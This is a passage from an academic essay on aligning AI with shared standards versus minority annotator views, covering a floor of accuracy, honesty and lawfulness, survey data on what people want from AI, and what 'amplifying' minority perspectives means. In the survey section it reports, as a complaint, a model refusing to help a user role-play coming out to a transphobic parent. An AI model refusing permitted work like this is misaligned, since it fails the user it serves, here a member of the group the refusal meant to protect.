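Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that AI should first meet a floor of shared standards, and that a view that violates this floor should get no weight, however many people hold it. A model should pursue competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, it can adapt to local conventions, such as language and date formats, and to legitimate trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation.

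Sorensen and colleagues also allow developers to exclude some views, for example on grounds of safety. Kazeev and Phan think the field treats such limits as secondary to representing people, and that developers should instead put them first and state them openly. They point out that about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. The three objectors make up the same share of the panel, so a rule that favoured minorities of that size would favour this belief too.

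The floor would settle some disputes about the remark. If the remark makes a false claim about the group, a model should label it false however the annotators voted. If it is a tasteless joke, accuracy does not decide whether a platform should tolerate it, and that choice seems to be one of the trade-offs that Kazeev and Phan leave open.

Critics could say that the minimum standards reflect Western values. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but answer that each standard can be tested without relying on popular opinion, since accuracy can be checked against facts and competence against results.

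This answer is convincing for factual claims but weaker for moral ones. By Kazeev and Phan's own account, physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a model could endorse it without lying. Only competence could then rule it out, because of the harm to children's development and mental health. But they also say that the user's goal determines which results count, and that choosing between contested goals is a legitimate trade-off. Someone still has to decide that the child's welfare counts for more than the parent's goal, because this does not follow from the four standards.

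### What people ask of AI

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found partial support for such a floor. They analysed an earlier survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

The respondents disagreed about what truthfulness meant. Some asked for sources or expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted unpopular or "politically incorrect" facts. Two people could therefore both demand accuracy and still disagree about whether a model should call a remark harmful.

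Respondents disagreed about restrictions on what AI may say. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% were in favour, 23% were against and the rest had mixed feelings. One respondent complained that a model had refused to help them role-play coming out to a transphobic parent. A refusal like this may be meant to protect a minority but can fail a member of it, which is another reason not to assume that labelling more content "harmful" always serves the group.

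About 18% did not want AI to be biased or to influence their opinions. Some of them complained of a Western or "white male" outlook and others of a "woke" one. Many of these people would probably be angry if a company secretly gave the group's members extra votes. If the company announced the rule, they could at least argue against it.

These results are only indirect evidence about the remark, because the survey did not ask who should decide what is harmful. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, and few came from poorer countries. They wrote only about 40 words each, so someone who left out a value did not necessarily reject it. Two people who independently coded a sample of the answers reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.49.

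Many respondents, however, distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. A platform could apply this distinction by hiding the remark behind a notice that members of the group had objected to it, and letting readers choose to see the remark. The platform would still have to choose the default, but that choice would restrict readers less.

### Two meanings of amplification

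When Chochlakis and colleagues write that models amplify the perspectives of minority annotators, they mean the measured improvement that follows an annotator's own demonstrations. Vitsakis and colleagues use "amplify" in a political sense, to mean giving a minority's views more influence over decisions.

A large gain does not imply much influence. Suppose a model's F1 score with one of the objectors rises from 0.30 to 0.45 after it sees that person's labels, while its score with a majority annotator rises from 0.60 to 0.65 after it sees that annotator's labels. The objector's gain is three times as large, but the model still matches the majority annotator better. If a platform puts majority labels in its prompts, as most datasets would lead it to do, the gain from the objector's labels never affects a post.

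A group's influence can also grow without any measured gain in prediction accuracy. If a moderator gives the group seven jury seats, the verdict on the remark changes even though the program predicts each juror no better than before. A model that already leaned towards the objectors' answers would have a similar effect if it labelled a million posts without any demonstrations.

Measured gain would become political amplification only if someone first chose the objectors' labels as demonstrations for a system in use. The resulting answers would then have to persist through later steps, such as averaging with other predictions or tuning that causes preference collapse. Finally, someone would have to act on those answers, for example by removing posts, sending posts to reviewers or training another model on the labels.

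Even then, the platform might be amplifying the objectors' habit of labelling posts "harmful" rather than their judgement about which posts are harmful. To check, it could compare its decisions with and without the objectors' demonstrations and ask other members of the group about the posts whose treatment changed. If the model had learned only to label posts "harmful" more often, the group's members would consider some of those posts harmless.
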